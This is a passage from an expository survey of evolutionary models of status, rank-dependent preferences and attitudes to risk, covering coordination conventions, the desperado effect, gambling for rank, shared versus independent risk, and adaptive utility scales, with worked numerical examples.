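Engseld's main question is whether status can replace height as the cue. Any lasting rule makes the people it favours successful, so if taller people lead, they also gain status. Someone who starts going by status will therefore agree with the height-users most of the time. Status is also easier to read than height among people of nearly average height. If height follows a bell curve, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes a quarter of a standard deviation, while moving from the 89th to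 the 99th takes more than four times as much. Both moves raise a person's success equally, because each lets them lead against another tenth of the population. People near the average who look almost equally tall may therefore differ clearly in success, and those who go by status make fewer mistakes about them.

Engseld proves that, under favourable conditions, this advantage is enough for users of status to take over completely. People who use a different trait can't displace them afterwards, because no other trait matches status perfectly and those people would miscoordinate more often. The proof makes the generous assumptions that observers judge past success as accurately as height, and that children inherit their parents' status unchanged while height regresses towards the mean. The strength of selection also has to vary enough that growth is sometimes concentrated among people for whom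 status is the better cue. Engseld leaves open whether a mixture of strategies could last.

If status decides who leads later, people have a reason to care about it in other dealings. Engseld argues that a responder offered almost nothing in an ultimatum game should refuse, since accepting would raise the proposer's status and could force the responder to yield in a future meeting. Similarly, the value of a lottery prize would depend partly on the rank it brings. People who think ahead could behave this way without valuing status for its own sake.

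### Labels that cost nothing

Gambling for a rank seems wasteful if people could use a visible label, such as a hat, to settle who takes which role. Herold and Kuzmics (2020) study such labels in *The evolution of taking roles*. Players choose one of several labels at no cost, and how they act depends on the label of the person they meet. In a stable population, people with different labels take different roles, and people with the same label choose at random.

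With Staab's payoffs of 5 and 1 and two labels, people with the top label lead when they meet people with the bottom one. Everybody would like the top label, so at equilibrium 25 out of 26 people have it, and the average payoff is 0.99, hardly better than the 5/6 they would get with no labels. Adding more ranks doesn't help much, because people at the bottom never get more than 1 and, when everyone can choose their label freely, no other rank can average more than the bottom one.

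Staab's model solves this problem by making it costly to change rank. A person can't become rich just by deciding to, so the top ranks don't fill up, and the average social good reaches 3. The bottom ranks stay occupied because people who lost their gambles have no way out that would leave them better off on average.

Free labels work better without a hierarchy. Suppose three labels form a circle, in which *A* leads against *B*, *B* against *C*, and *C* against *A*. Each label is equally attractive, so a third of the population adopts each one, and the average payoff is 2.28. As more labels are added in the same way, people meet their own label less often and the average approaches 3. Herold and Kuzmics show that such egalitarian arrangements can be evolutionarily stable when the number of labels is odd. Staab also allows conventions between the two extremes, in which each person leads against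 some people and yields to the rest without following a single order of wealth. People can therefore solve the coordination problem without ranking everyone from top to bottom.

Hierarchies of free labels also need a game in which followers benefit from being led. Herold and Kuzmics distinguish these anti-coordination games from conflict games, in which everyone wants the opponent to yield, whatever they do themselves. In the earlier hawk-dove game over a prize worth 2, a dove gets nothing from a hawk, while people who choose at random average 1/2, so nobody would keep a label that required them to always play dove. Everyone would take the top label, and the hierarchy would collapse. Egalitarian arrangements are possible in some conflict games, but they are more fragile, because a new label to which all the others yield would take over the population.

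### People with nothing to lose

The difference between joint tasks and conflicts matters even more if rank affects an animal's whole life. Biologists long held that territory owners usually beat intruders because both sides respect ownership, a convention that saves them a fight. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, objects that this can't work for long-lasting territories if animals need one to breed and vacant ones are rare. An intruder that followed the convention would yield to every owner and probably never reproduce, so it would lose little by fighting, even if it died.

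In the hawk-dove game, a fight over a prize of 2 that costs the loser 4 gives each side −1 on average, so yielding, which gives 0, is better. But the cost of losing includes the offspring an animal could otherwise have had later. If the convention leaves an animal few future offspring to lose, that cost might fall to 1. Fighting would then give 1/2 on average, and the animal would stop following the convention. Parker and Rubenstein reach a related condition in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*. Either side of an asymmetry can become the one that yields, but the arrangement lasts only if breaking it would lead to a damaging enough fight.

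Grafen calls this the desperado effect and applies it to any cue that creates permanent losers, such as adult size. Age is an exception only when the old take precedence, because young animals that yield can then expect others to yield to them later. If the young took precedence, the old would lose for the rest of their lives and have no reason to avoid a fight.

Wealth and past success look more like size than like age. In Engseld's model, people who have done badly must keep yielding, and their children inherit their low status. In Staab's, the poorest person yields in every meeting. Even so, that person gets 1 each time and would get 0 by resisting, so resisting leaves them worse off as long as meetings are separate and followers get a useful share. The coordination argument is plausible for a joint hunt whose catch feeds everyone who took part. It is much weaker for access to mates, which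 Staab also counts as a social good, if those who yield get almost none.

### Does the motive have to be status?

Staab's utility v is expected fitness under the convention that the richer person leads. Someone who wanted only fitness and understood this convention would take the same gambles as someone who maximises v. Staab points out that a fixed habit of taking one gamble wouldn't work, because the best gamble depends on what others choose. But people who maximise fitness directly adjust to those choices just as well.

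Staab's stable type also has preferences about the meetings themselves. In one version, the richer person wants to lead and the poorer person wants to yield, whatever the other does. Two such people never choose at random. Selfish people might, because each wants to do the opposite of what they expect the other to do. Staab's type therefore has a way to settle who leads that selfish people lack, although half of it is the poorer person's preference for yielding.

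Rank preferences protect the population from miscoordination, but they don't give their holders an advantage over selfish neighbours. When types are hidden and matching is random, no other type can outdo the selfish one. Staab's argument that mutants who use the cue will invade assumes that residents keep choosing exactly as before, but selfish residents may choose differently.

Suppose consumption already varies in a population where a tenth of the people let the richer person lead, while the rest are selfish and haven't settled on a convention. In one equilibrium, the selfish people lead 81 per cent of the time when they are richer and 93 per cent of the time when they are poorer. Everyone, whether richer or poorer, then faces an opponent who leads with probability 5/6, so both types earn 5/6 and neither spreads. If the convention's followers exceed a sixth of the population, a selfish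 person who is richer does best to lead every time, and the poorer one then does best to yield. Everyone ends up following the convention, but the selfish people gain as much from it as those who prefer it.

The two motives lead to different behavior when circumstances change. A selfish person would stop gambling if nobody could see the winnings, or if people began to settle roles by age or another cue that doesn't reduce fitness. Someone who valued rank for its own sake would keep gambling. In the example, the usual gamble would then reduce expected fitness by about 0.09 with no benefit. A taste for rank could still do better than selfishness if working out the local convention were difficult and the taste made it unnecessary, but Staab's model doesn't include this difficulty.

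## The case that rank itself brings offspring

In Staab's model, rank matters because people use it to decide who leads. Rank can also affect fitness more directly. If females mate with the highest-ranked male, or a group feeds and protects its members in order of rank, a person's number of offspring depends on their rank as well as on what they own. Someone whose utility is the same function as their fitness prefers whatever gives them more offspring, including higher rank.

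Whether such a person gains by harming others depends on whom they are ranked against. Suppose firms in the output game meet in pairs, and the firm that earns more gets all the offspring. A firm that produces 1/2 never earns less than its rival, so selection favours it even in an infinite population. If offspring instead depend on a firm's rank among all the firms in a large population, a firm that overproduces among selfish ones outranks only its own rival.

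In a large population, someone who wants rank and someone who wants money therefore make the same choices, as the boat crews on the lake did, if they know what each choice will bring. They differ over gambles, so most research on rank and fitness is about risk.

### Gambling for a higher place

Robson (1990), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk*, supposed that people care about their wealth w and their rank r, the share of the population that is no richer than they are. Robson's evolutionary reason was half a joke. If the caveman with the biggest mammoth got the best dinner companion, cavemen would come to value their place in the ranking of kills as well as the meat. In the simplest version, utility is

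u(w) + λr

where λ is the value of moving from the bottom of the population to the top. The function u has diminishing returns, so without the rank term nobody would accept a fair bet.

If u is the natural logarithm, a person with a wealth of 10 who bets 1 on a coin toss lowers their average u by 0.005. But if more people are just above them than just below, the bet can still raise their expected rank. If winning would put them ahead of another 12 per cent of the population and losing would put them behind another 4 per cent, their expected rank rises by 4 percentage points. That is worth 0.04 if λ is 1, so they accept the bet.

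Robson used this to explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, a puzzle Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had tackled in 1948. Their utility curve had diminishing returns at low and high wealth and increasing returns in between. Critics objected that the middle range was fixed in money terms, so people would move past it as their country grew richer. In Robson's model, the range moves with the population's wealth. If most people's wealth clusters around one level, only people below that level gamble, whatever the level is.

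Robson calls a distribution of wealth stable if nobody in it wants to take a fair bet. A pyramid, with fewer people at each higher level, is stable as long as a step up in rank is worth no more to people who are already rich or high-ranked than to others. Equality is never stable, because a tiny gain would take a person past nearly everyone. Robson's 1992 article adds that a stable distribution may have a middle class.

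Anyone who rises in rank pushes somebody else down, and gamblers ignore this harm to others. Robson shows that they may take bets even when some other arrangement would give everybody a higher expected utility. A tax that made gamblers take the harm into account would tend to fall on the bets of the poor, while the rich would tend to receive a subsidy.

### Why the gambling starts again

In Robson's model, people have no reason to gamble once the distribution is stable. *Status, Intertemporal Choice, and Risk-Taking* (Ray and Robson, 2012) explains why they might start again in every generation. Parents leave part of their wealth to their children, and each extra unit adds less to the children's wealth than the one before. Poor families therefore catch up with rich ones, and as they converge, people return to gambling. In the long run all families leave the same amount, so each generation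 starts out equal, and gambling then makes its members' consumption unequal.

If only rank matters and every step up is worth the same, people gamble until consumption is spread evenly between zero and twice the average. Their average rank is 1/2, the same as if nobody gambled. Ray and Robson prove that when consumption matters too, gambling leaves people worse off than they could be, whether or not rank has diminishing returns.

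The result depends on the tendency towards equality. Ray and Robson also consider a case where only rank matters and each extra unit of inheritance adds at least as much as the one before. Families then stay unequal, and there is an equilibrium in which nobody gambles and almost every family keeps its rank forever.

A further difficulty is that if wealth and rank both have diminishing returns, the model puts average consumption below the median, whereas in real populations a few rich people pull the average above it. The model can put the average above the median if the top ranks are worth disproportionately more than the middle ones, which would make sense if a few males had most of the offspring. But Robson's models of status and gambling, including the one with Ray, take the value of rank as given, so they don't explain why the top ranks would be worth so much more, or why people value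 rank at all.

### Marriage without a taste for status

Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1992), in *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, model people who don't value rank for itself. In their model, status determines how well a person does in getting goods that markets don't allocate. Weiss and Fershtman (1998), in *Social status and economic performance*, give marriage partners and friendships as examples of such goods.

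Suppose men's wealth is spread evenly between 9 and 11, women's wealth is spread evenly between 5 and 15, and couples pool what they have. Everyone prefers a richer partner, so the richest man marries the richest woman, the next richest marries the next, and so on. In any other arrangement, some man and woman would both do better by leaving their partners for each other. A man with wealth w and rank r among men then lives in a household with

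w + 5 + 10r

A man with 10 units of wealth marries a woman with 10. If he had 11, he would marry a woman with 15, so one extra unit of his own would bring him five more through marriage. He behaves as though he cared about rank, although he wants only a rich household. If household wealth determines how many children survive, the formula also describes his fitness.

This gives fathers a strong reason to save for their sons. But if every father saves one unit more, the order and the marriages stay the same. Fathers would lose this reason to save if their society matched couples by ancestry. Cole and colleagues find that such a model can have several equilibria, and they use this to explain how countries can grow at different rates even if people everywhere want the same things.

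The incentive is stronger if one man can have several wives. Robson's *The evolution of attitudes to risk* (1996) considers men who want as many offspring as possible and women who choose among them by relative wealth. Dekel and Scotchmer's *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (1999) summarises his result that these men choose very risky lotteries if they gamble at all.

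### When the winner has all the offspring

Dekel and Scotchmer study an extreme form of rank-dependent fitness. In their main model, males from an infinite population meet in groups of m, and each takes a gamble determined by his genes. The male with the best outcome has m offspring and the others have none. Their closest example is the male elephant seal. Only about 9 per cent of the males that researchers followed ever bred.

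One might expect selection to produce risk-takers here, but in small groups it need not. Consider three options that all give 1 on average:

- a safe option, which always gives 1
- a moderate gamble, which gives 3/2 with probability 2/3 and otherwise nothing
- a long shot, which gives 5/2 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 1/4

In pairs, the moderate gamble beats the safe option two times out of three, the long shot beats the moderate gamble five times out of nine, and the safe option beats the long shot two times out of three. Each option loses to another, so none can take over. The three types can coexist if one-seventh of the population plays safe and three-sevenths take each gamble, but Dekel and Scotchmer didn't check whether this mixture is stable.

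In large groups somebody usually gets lucky, so only the best outcomes matter. When the choice is between the safe option and the long shot, the long shot takes over in groups of five or more. A lone gambler among four safe players wins a third of the time, compared with a fifth for the average group member. Dekel and Scotchmer prove more generally that in large enough groups selection favours whichever gamble is more likely to produce the highest outcomes.

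If group size varied, a male who wanted to finish first would therefore do better than one with a fixed taste for risk. If the others played safe, he would play safe in a pair and take the long shot in a group of five, maximising his expected offspring in both cases.

Selection is weaker when the whole population competes and a single winner fathers the next generation. For example, a gamble that gives 1 or 2 at even odds is never worse than one that gives 0 or 2 at even odds, and it takes over when males compete in separate groups. But when a large population competes as a whole, the winner almost always has 2, so each type wins about in proportion to its numbers. With occasional mutations, the population drifts back and forth between the two types. A gamble then reliably takes over only if its top prize is larger than the other's.

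### Do the poor or the middling gamble?

Robson's models typically predict that people in the middle of the distribution gamble most, and that people gamble more in more equal societies. Hopkins (2018), in *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour*, points out that surveys and lottery sales suggest otherwise. In one survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, people in more unequal countries took more risks. Hopkins explains this by distinguishing inequality in what people start with from inequality in what they compete for.

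In this model, people first decide whether to gamble, then spend part of their wealth on competing and consume the rest. Rewards, such as marriage partners, go to them in order of how much they spend on competing. In Hopkins's example utility is

(consumption × reward) to the power 0.4

so there are diminishing returns to both. Both wealth and rewards are spread evenly over a range.

| Range of wealth | Range of rewards | Who wants to gamble |
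|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | nobody |
| 1 to 5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | the poorest 36% |
| 0.5 to 5.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | the poorest 9% |

More unequal rewards give people at the bottom more reason to gamble, because they can expect very little unless they move up. More unequal wealth has the opposite effect, because a given win takes a person past fewer rivals. (Hopkins states that nobody gambles in the last case, but with these numbers people whose wealth is below 0.96 still gain by gambling.) Societies with more unequal wealth can therefore have more gambling if their rewards are also more unequal, and the gambling then makes wealth even more unequal.

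This also changes what Robson's argument implies about equality. In a version with utility √(consumption × reward) and an average wealth of 1/2, rewards ranging from 0.1 to 0.9 lead people to gamble until wealth ranges at least from 0.06 to 0.94. If rewards range only from 0.4 to 0.6, a wealth range of 0.33 to 0.67 is stable. Wealth can stay almost equal if high and low ranks bring nearly the same rewards.

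An earlier draft, Hopkins (2012), applies the model to young men of low status, who commit a large share of crimes and take many other risks. The number of children varies more among men than among women, especially where some men have several wives, so men at the bottom have more to gain by moving up. A man who expects to have no children anyway loses little fitness if a gamble fails, much like the animals without a territory in Grafen's desperado effect.

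### When everyone shares the same luck

Selection can favour people who compare themselves with others even if high rank brings no rewards. Robson showed this in another 1996 article, *A Biological Basis for Expected and Non-Expected Utility*, which distinguishes between risks that each person faces independently and risks that affect everyone at once.

Suppose every parent has either 4 offspring or 1, at even odds, and reproduces alone. If each parent's luck is independent, half of a large population has 4 offspring and half has 1, so the population multiplies by 2.5 in every generation. If they all face the same draw, perhaps because a drought affects everyone, the population multiplies by 4 in good generations and by 1 in bad ones. One good and one bad generation together multiply it by 4, so long-run growth is

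√(4 × 1) = 2

per generation. Each parent expects 2.5 offspring in both cases, but after twenty generations the type with independent luck will typically be about 87 times as numerous.

The types differ because selection acts on shares of the population, so an extra offspring counts for more in a generation when others have few. One more offspring is a quarter of the average parent's number when that average is 4, and equal to it when the average is 1. People who share everyone else's luck therefore have most of their offspring in the generations when each one adds least to their share.

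Curry's *Decision making under uncertainty and the evolution of interdependent preferences* (2001) turned this into a theory of preferences. If people care about their own offspring relative to the population average, choosing a gamble becomes a game, because the average depends on everyone else's choices. Curry shows that the game has only one equilibrium distribution of choices, and that it is also the best one for long-run reproduction.

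Suppose people can choose between the shared gamble, which gives 4 or 1, and a safe option that always gives 2. The last two columns of the table show a person's expected offspring as a multiple of the population average.

| Share who gamble | Average offspring, good or bad generation | Long-run growth | Gambler's relative offspring | Safe player's relative offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 or 2 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
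| 1/4 | 2.5 or 1.75 | 2.09 | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| 1/2 | 3 or 1.5 | 2.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3/4 | 3.5 or 1.25 | 2.09 | 0.97 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 4 or 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Someone who cares about relative offspring gambles if fewer than half of the others do and plays safe if more than half do. The population settles with half of its members gambling, which is where growth is fastest. People who only wanted the highest expected number of offspring would always gamble, since gambling yields 2.5 on average and playing safe yields 2, and their numbers would grow more slowly.

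This is a preference about relative payoff, not rank, and it involves no spite, since one person in a large population can't change the average. If luck is independent, the average is also predictable, and someone with this preference makes the same choices as someone who ignores others. A type whose members each toss a coin to decide whether to gamble, without comparing themselves with anyone, also grows by 2.12, so this preference isn't the only one that works.

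Economists disagree about how general the effect is. According to Robson and Robalino's *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (2025), Robatto and Szentes showed in 2013 that the difference between shared and independent risk disappears if births and deaths occur continuously and don't depend on age. Robson and Samuelson found in 2019 that the difference generally returns when fertility and mortality do depend on age, though independent risk isn't always better. Robson and Robalino also report 2024 experiments in which people treated the two kinds of risk differently, even though they shared the risk only with others in the laboratory.

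### Does anyone need a built-in taste for rank?

The marriage example suggests an objection to the claim that people have a taste for rank. The man acts as though he values rank, but he only wants a rich household, and rank is his means of getting one. Truyts credits Andrew Postlewaite with the general argument that a utility function that includes status can be shorthand for a model in which people want ordinary goods and status helps them get those goods. Weiss and Fershtman compare this to how economists treat money. Some put money directly into the utility function, while others model how it helps people trade.

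Postlewaite (1998), in *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences*, explains that economists tend to avoid including relative position in utility functions because models that do so often allow such a wide range of behaviour that they predict very little. If status is only a means, its value has to come from something researchers can identify, and the value of status should change when that thing changes. In the marriage example, if all women were equally rich, a man's rank would make no difference to his household and he would stop caring about it, whereas a man with a built-in taste for rank would still want to be ahead.

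The usual reply is that people with a built-in taste for rank don't have to learn what it does for them. Robson and Robalino make a similar argument about why people enjoy food and sex even though selection depends only on offspring. Individuals have few children, so they can't learn much from how many they have. Suppose option A gives 2 offspring with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise, while option B gives 2 with probability 1/3 and 1 otherwise. Someone who tries each option once and keeps the one that gave more, or tosses a coin after a tie, will settle on B a third of the time. Someone born preferring A always chooses it, and has on average about 7 per cent more offspring than the learner does after the trial. At that rate, people with the inherited preference double in number relative to the learners in about ten generations.

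By the same reasoning, natural selection would favour an inherited taste for rank if high rank had brought more offspring for many generations. In Robson and Robalino's account, inherited tastes reflect what was true for a long line of ancestors, and individuals learn what is true locally. People might then be born wanting rank but learn whether hunting, cattle or university degrees will bring it.

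But people who already enjoy food and sex can learn that rank is useful by seeing that high-ranked people eat better and attract more partners, without tracking how rank affects their number of children. A separate taste for rank helps if the link between rank and these benefits is hard to see, or if the benefits come too late for anyone to learn from them. It becomes a disadvantage once higher rank no longer leads to more offspring.

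## Rank as a way to measure one's own outcomes

People may also come to judge outcomes by rank even if high rank brings them nothing and they have no wish to beat anyone. Suppose a person can feel only a few distinct levels of satisfaction, which have to cover everything that might happen. The best way to spread those levels depends on which outcomes are common. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares this to measuring a voltage. The meter's user learns almost nothing if they set the range too high, because the needle doesn't move, or too low, because it jumps to the end of the dial.

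### Why a coarse scale follows rank

In Robson's model, a person chooses between two options whose values come independently from the same distribution. The person can tell only whether each value is above or below some threshold. If the two values lie on opposite sides, the person picks the better one. If they lie on the same side, the person guesses, and is wrong half the time. Let F be the share of outcomes that fall below the threshold. The chance of a wrong choice is then

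½F² + ½(1 − F)²

The chance of a wrong choice is smallest when F is 1/2, so the best threshold is the median outcome. With that threshold, the choice is wrong 25 per cent of the time. If nine-tenths of outcomes fall below the threshold, the choice is wrong 41 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

With more thresholds, the person confuses two values only if they fall in the same interval. The chance of this is smallest when every interval is equally likely, so three thresholds belong at the quartiles and nine at the deciles. With N thresholds in the best places, the chance of a wrong choice is

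1 / (2(N + 1))

or 1/8 for three thresholds and 1/20 for nine.

Suppose a forager finds between 0 and 100 berries at a time, and the share of finds of x or fewer is √(x/100). Half of all finds are then below 25. The best three thresholds are about 6, 25 and 56. With these thresholds, the forager feels the difference between 5 berries and 10, but not between 60 and 95. If utility is the share of thresholds that an outcome exceeds, utility approaches the outcome's percentile rank as the number of thresholds grows.

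The formula is the same as for a rank preference, but it ranks each find among the forager's own possible finds, not against what other foragers get. Robson and Robalino suggest that the model could also describe a concern with status if the choices people face vary with the incomes around them. In a town where most jobs pay between $40,000 and $60,000, people benefit from feeling a difference of $2,000 within that range, but it hardly matters if $200,000 and $250,000 feel the same. A salary's utility would then roughly follow its rank among salaries in the town.

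The advantage of this scale comes entirely from the limits of perception. If extra thresholds required almost no resources, people would have enough of them to hardly ever choose wrongly. Their utility would still follow rank, but they would make the same choices as someone with a fixed scale and equally sharp perception, and selection would favour neither.

### When large mistakes matter more than small ones

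If the aim is to make the fewest mistakes, choosing 24 berries over 25 is as bad as choosing 5 over 95. Robson points out that if the aim is instead to maximize expected fitness, a single threshold should be at the mean, which for the forager is 33 berries rather than 25. With the higher threshold, the forager chooses wrongly slightly more often but gets 46.2 berries on average instead of 45.8. With perfect perception, the average would be 50.

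Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, extended this to many thresholds. Suppose that outcomes in some region have density f and that the thresholds there are a distance h apart. Two values fall in the same interval with probability (fh)². The person then chooses wrongly half the time, and the average difference between the two values is h/3. The expected loss from that interval is therefore

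f²h³ / 6

For a given number of thresholds, the total loss is smallest when their density is proportional to f^(2/3). Under Robson's original aim, the best density is proportional to f itself (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2023, *Adaptive utility*). Netzer's thresholds still cluster where outcomes are common, but less tightly, because wide gaps elsewhere would allow rare but large losses.

| Berries found | Utility with the fewest mistakes | Utility with the least lost fitness |
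|---|---|---|
| 6.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 56.25 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only Robson's scale depends purely on rank. If every gap between finds above the median became eight times as wide, the median find would keep a utility of 0.50 on Robson's scale but fall from 0.40 to 0.25 on Netzer's. Netzer's aim is more plausible, because selection acts on fitness and not on the number of mistakes. It leads to a utility that depends on the size of the gaps as well as on rank.

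Both scales can affect how people gamble. If outcomes cluster around a typical level, utility rises faster and faster up to that level, then more and more slowly above it. Netzer uses this to explain the S-shaped value functions that psychologists have proposed. Suppose outcomes range from 0 to 100, and their density rises in a straight line to a peak at 50 and falls symmetrically after it. On the percentile scale, a guaranteed 25 has a utility of 0.125, while a coin toss between 0 and 50 has an average utility of 0.25. A guaranteed 75 has a utility of 0.875, while a coin toss between 50 and 100 has an average of 0.75. The same person therefore gambles when their prospects are poor and plays safe when they are good, much as people do in Robson's model of status.

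The gambling may be a side effect, though. Robson and Robalino describe a 2024 model by Netzer, Robson and two co-authors in which people observe each outcome of a gamble many times through a distorted scale. If they understand the gamble, they can correct for the distortion and choose the option with the highest average. The shape of the scale affects their choices only if they misunderstand the gamble, for example by treating two different outcomes as the same.

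### A scale that keeps adjusting

A scale that suits one season may be useless in the next, but Robson and colleagues show that a simple rule can keep it up to date. Whenever an outcome falls between two thresholds, both move a small step towards each other. A single threshold moves one step up after every outcome above it and one step down after every outcome below it. It stops drifting only at the median, where outcomes above and below it are equally common. With more thresholds, the rule eventually spaces them so that an outcome is equally likely to fall in any interval, and the person needs no prior knowledge of the distribution.

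Robson and Robalino report a simulation with nine thresholds in which the average outcome suddenly rises from 0.50 to 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1. An outcome exceeds an average of 4.5 thresholds before the change and 7.8 immediately afterwards. The thresholds then rise until outcomes again exceed an average of 4.5 of them, even though the average outcome stays at 0.83. Psychologists call this return to an earlier level of satisfaction the hedonic treadmill.

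The thresholds never quite catch up with outcomes that keep improving. Suppose a single threshold moves one step at a time while outcomes rise by a tenth of a step each time. Outcomes then exceed the threshold 55 per cent of the time. If they fell at the same rate, they would exceed it only 45 per cent of the time. People with such a scale would enjoy a rising income more than a steady one. Robson and Robalino think this may partly explain why wages rise with length of service even in jobs such as driving a bus, where long experience adds little.

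Animals also seem to judge rewards relative to what they are used to. Robson cites a 1949 experiment in which rats that were suddenly switched from a small reward to a large one ran faster than rats that had received the large one all along. In 1999, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found that many neurons in one part of the monkey brain responded more to whichever of two rewards the animal preferred. The same reward produced a stronger response when the alternative was worse than when it was better. The animals in these experiments were comparing rewards with their own alternatives, not with what other animals had, so the results support relative evaluation but don't show concern for status.

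An adjusting scale could also explain why success satisfies people for less time than they expect. Someone may work for years towards a promotion and then get used to it within months. Robson and Samuelson (2010) argue in *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities* that selection may favour a gap between the utility that guides a choice and the utility people experience afterwards. If so, disappointment after a promotion doesn't show that pursuing it lowered fitness.

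### Neighbours as a benchmark

Other people's results matter to a person when they help that person interpret their own. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a measuring tool for ranking possible actions. In their model, selection favours happiness that measures success against a benchmark, which changes over time to match what the individual could have achieved. The benchmark can be based on the individual's past results, which produces habits, and on the results of peers.

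Suppose a farmer tries a new planting method in a valley where every farm has the same weather. In a bad season the old method yields 5 and the new one 7, and in a good season they yield 15 and 17. If the farmer is happy with any harvest above 11, happiness depends only on the weather. If the farmer is happy with any harvest at least 1 above the neighbours' average, and the neighbours still use the old method, the new method makes the farmer happy in every season and the old one never does. The comparison removes the effect of the weather, so the farmer learns which method to use.

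Rayo and Becker draw a parallel with incentive pay. An employer who wants to reward effort may compare salespeople with their colleagues, because a slump in demand lowers everyone's sales, however hard each person worked. On this account, people should compare themselves mainly with others who face the same conditions. For example, a fishing crew learns more about how well it is doing from the catch of another boat on the same lake than from the wealth of a distant king.

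The comparison stops being useful if people can change the benchmark. A farmer who trampled the neighbours' crops would be happier without having a larger harvest or a better method. If trampling also lowers the farmer's own payoff, selection in a large population works against farmers who do it. The measuring argument therefore supports relative happiness where people can observe one another's results but can't easily affect them. A concern with relative payoffs also does the least damage under those conditions.

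### What other people's consumption reveals

People can also use their neighbours' results to decide what to do next. Samuelson's *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects* (2004; correction by Nöldeke and Samuelson, 2005) studies people who have incomplete information about their environment. Selection compensates by making their preferences respond to other people's consumption, even though that consumption doesn't itself affect their fitness.

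Suppose a forager can stay near camp and get 4 units of food, or go to a distant valley that yields 10 in wet years and nothing in dry ones. One year in three is wet, so the valley yields 3.3 on average and staying is better. In wet years four-fifths of neighbours have plenty of food, and in dry years only one-fifth do. If the forager checks one neighbour and finds they have plenty, the chance that the year is wet rises to 2/3 and the valley's average yield to 6.7. Going to the valley only when that neighbour has plenty yields 5.1 on average, about 27 per cent more than always staying.

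Suppose instead that the forager doesn't make this inference and always puts the chance of a wet year at 1/3. An unpleasant feeling could lead to the same choices. Let the forager's utility fall by 3 whenever a neighbour has more, and let neighbours have either 8 or 1. Next to a neighbour with 8, staying gives a utility of 4 − 3 = 1, and the valley gives an expected 1.3, because the forager would probably be behind in any case but has a chance to overtake. The forager therefore goes. Next to a neighbour with 1, staying gives 4 and the forager stays. An observer would say the forager takes risks out of envy, but the envy leads to the choices that bring the most food.

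This works only if the neighbour's wealth is evidence about conditions they both face. If neighbours had plenty only through personal luck, each envious trip to the valley would leave the forager 0.7 worse off on average. Good conditions must also favour the more ambitious choice. If the land near camp yielded 12 in wet years, a rich neighbour would be a reason to stay at home. Finally, the forager must not already draw the inference without envy. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) make the general point that utility should include only the part of an option's evolutionary value that people don't already understand.

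Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, derive a wish to keep up with the neighbours from a similar argument. Two people decide in turn how much of something to do. The best amount is the same for both, but neither knows it. Each has some private evidence, and they share an inherited inclination that reflects what was good for their ancestors. If all these sources are equally reliable, and the inherited inclination points to 10 and the first person's evidence to 16, the first person chooses the average, 13. The second person's own evidence points to 10. Given everything they both know, the best choice is the average of 10, 16 and 10, which is 12.

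The second person sees only the first one's choice of 13. Rayo and Robson show that the second person will nevertheless choose 12 if their utility is

fitness − 2 × (own choice − first person's choice)²

But this is a wish to resemble the neighbour, not to do better than them. If the first person's evidence had pointed to 4, they would have chosen 7 and the second person would have chosen 8, less than the 10 that the second person's own evidence suggested. Someone who wanted to be ahead would not cut back because a neighbour did. The argument explains why people raise their efforts when others do more, but it also predicts that they lower them when others do less.

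People should give more weight to a neighbour's choice where inherited information is more precise. If inherited information were eight times as reliable as private evidence, the weight on the neighbour's choice would rise from 2/3 to 9/10. Rayo and Robson connect this with experiments on monkeys, which have no inborn fear of snakes but quickly learn it by watching a frightened monkey. Teaching them to fear flowers in the same way is much harder.

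A built-in response becomes harmful once the person who has it understands the situation. If the second person works out what a choice of 13 implies, their own estimate rises to 12, and the pull towards the neighbour then takes them past it to 12.7. The response also persists when a neighbour's wealth carries no information. Someone who reasons about conditions would ignore a neighbour's lottery win, but someone with the forager's envy would still be envious and would behave just like a status-seeker there.

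### Ranking the outcomes of a gamble

Rank-dependent expected utility, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982, also involves a private ranking, but here a person ranks the possible outcomes of a single gamble. Expected utility multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability. In Quiggin's theory, the weight on an outcome is instead

w(chance of that outcome or a better one) − w(chance of a better one)

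where w is an increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. If w(q) = q, the weights are the ordinary probabilities. Suppose a gamble gives 0, 50 or 100 with equal probability, and utility equals the amount won.

| Outcome | Probability | Pessimist's weight, w(q) = q² | Optimist's weight, w(q) = √q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
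| Value of the gamble | 50 | 27.8 | 69.7 |

The weights depend on the order of the outcomes, not on the gaps between them. If the top prize rose from 100 to 1,000, the pessimist would still give it a weight of 0.11.

Distorted probability weights can lead people to turn down gambles that would raise their fitness, but Florian Herold and Nick Netzer argue in *Second-best probability weighting* (2023) that they may also correct for a distortion in how people value outcomes. Suppose a coarse scale makes a prize of 100 feel like 50. Someone who uses the true probabilities will value a one-in-ten chance of that prize at 5 and prefer a certain 8, although the gamble yields 10 on average. Someone who treats the one-in-ten chance as one in five will value it at 10 and choose the gamble. The correction is imperfect, because the same person will overvalue a one-in-ten chance of a small prize that they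 value accurately. But if selection can't change the scale, it may still favour the distorted weights.

### Optimists and pessimists in games

In a game, the uncertainty is about what other players will do. Schipper (2005), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Optimism, Pessimism and Complete Ignorance*, studies players who maximise

(1 − δ) · expected payoff + δ · [α · best case + (1 − α) · worst case]

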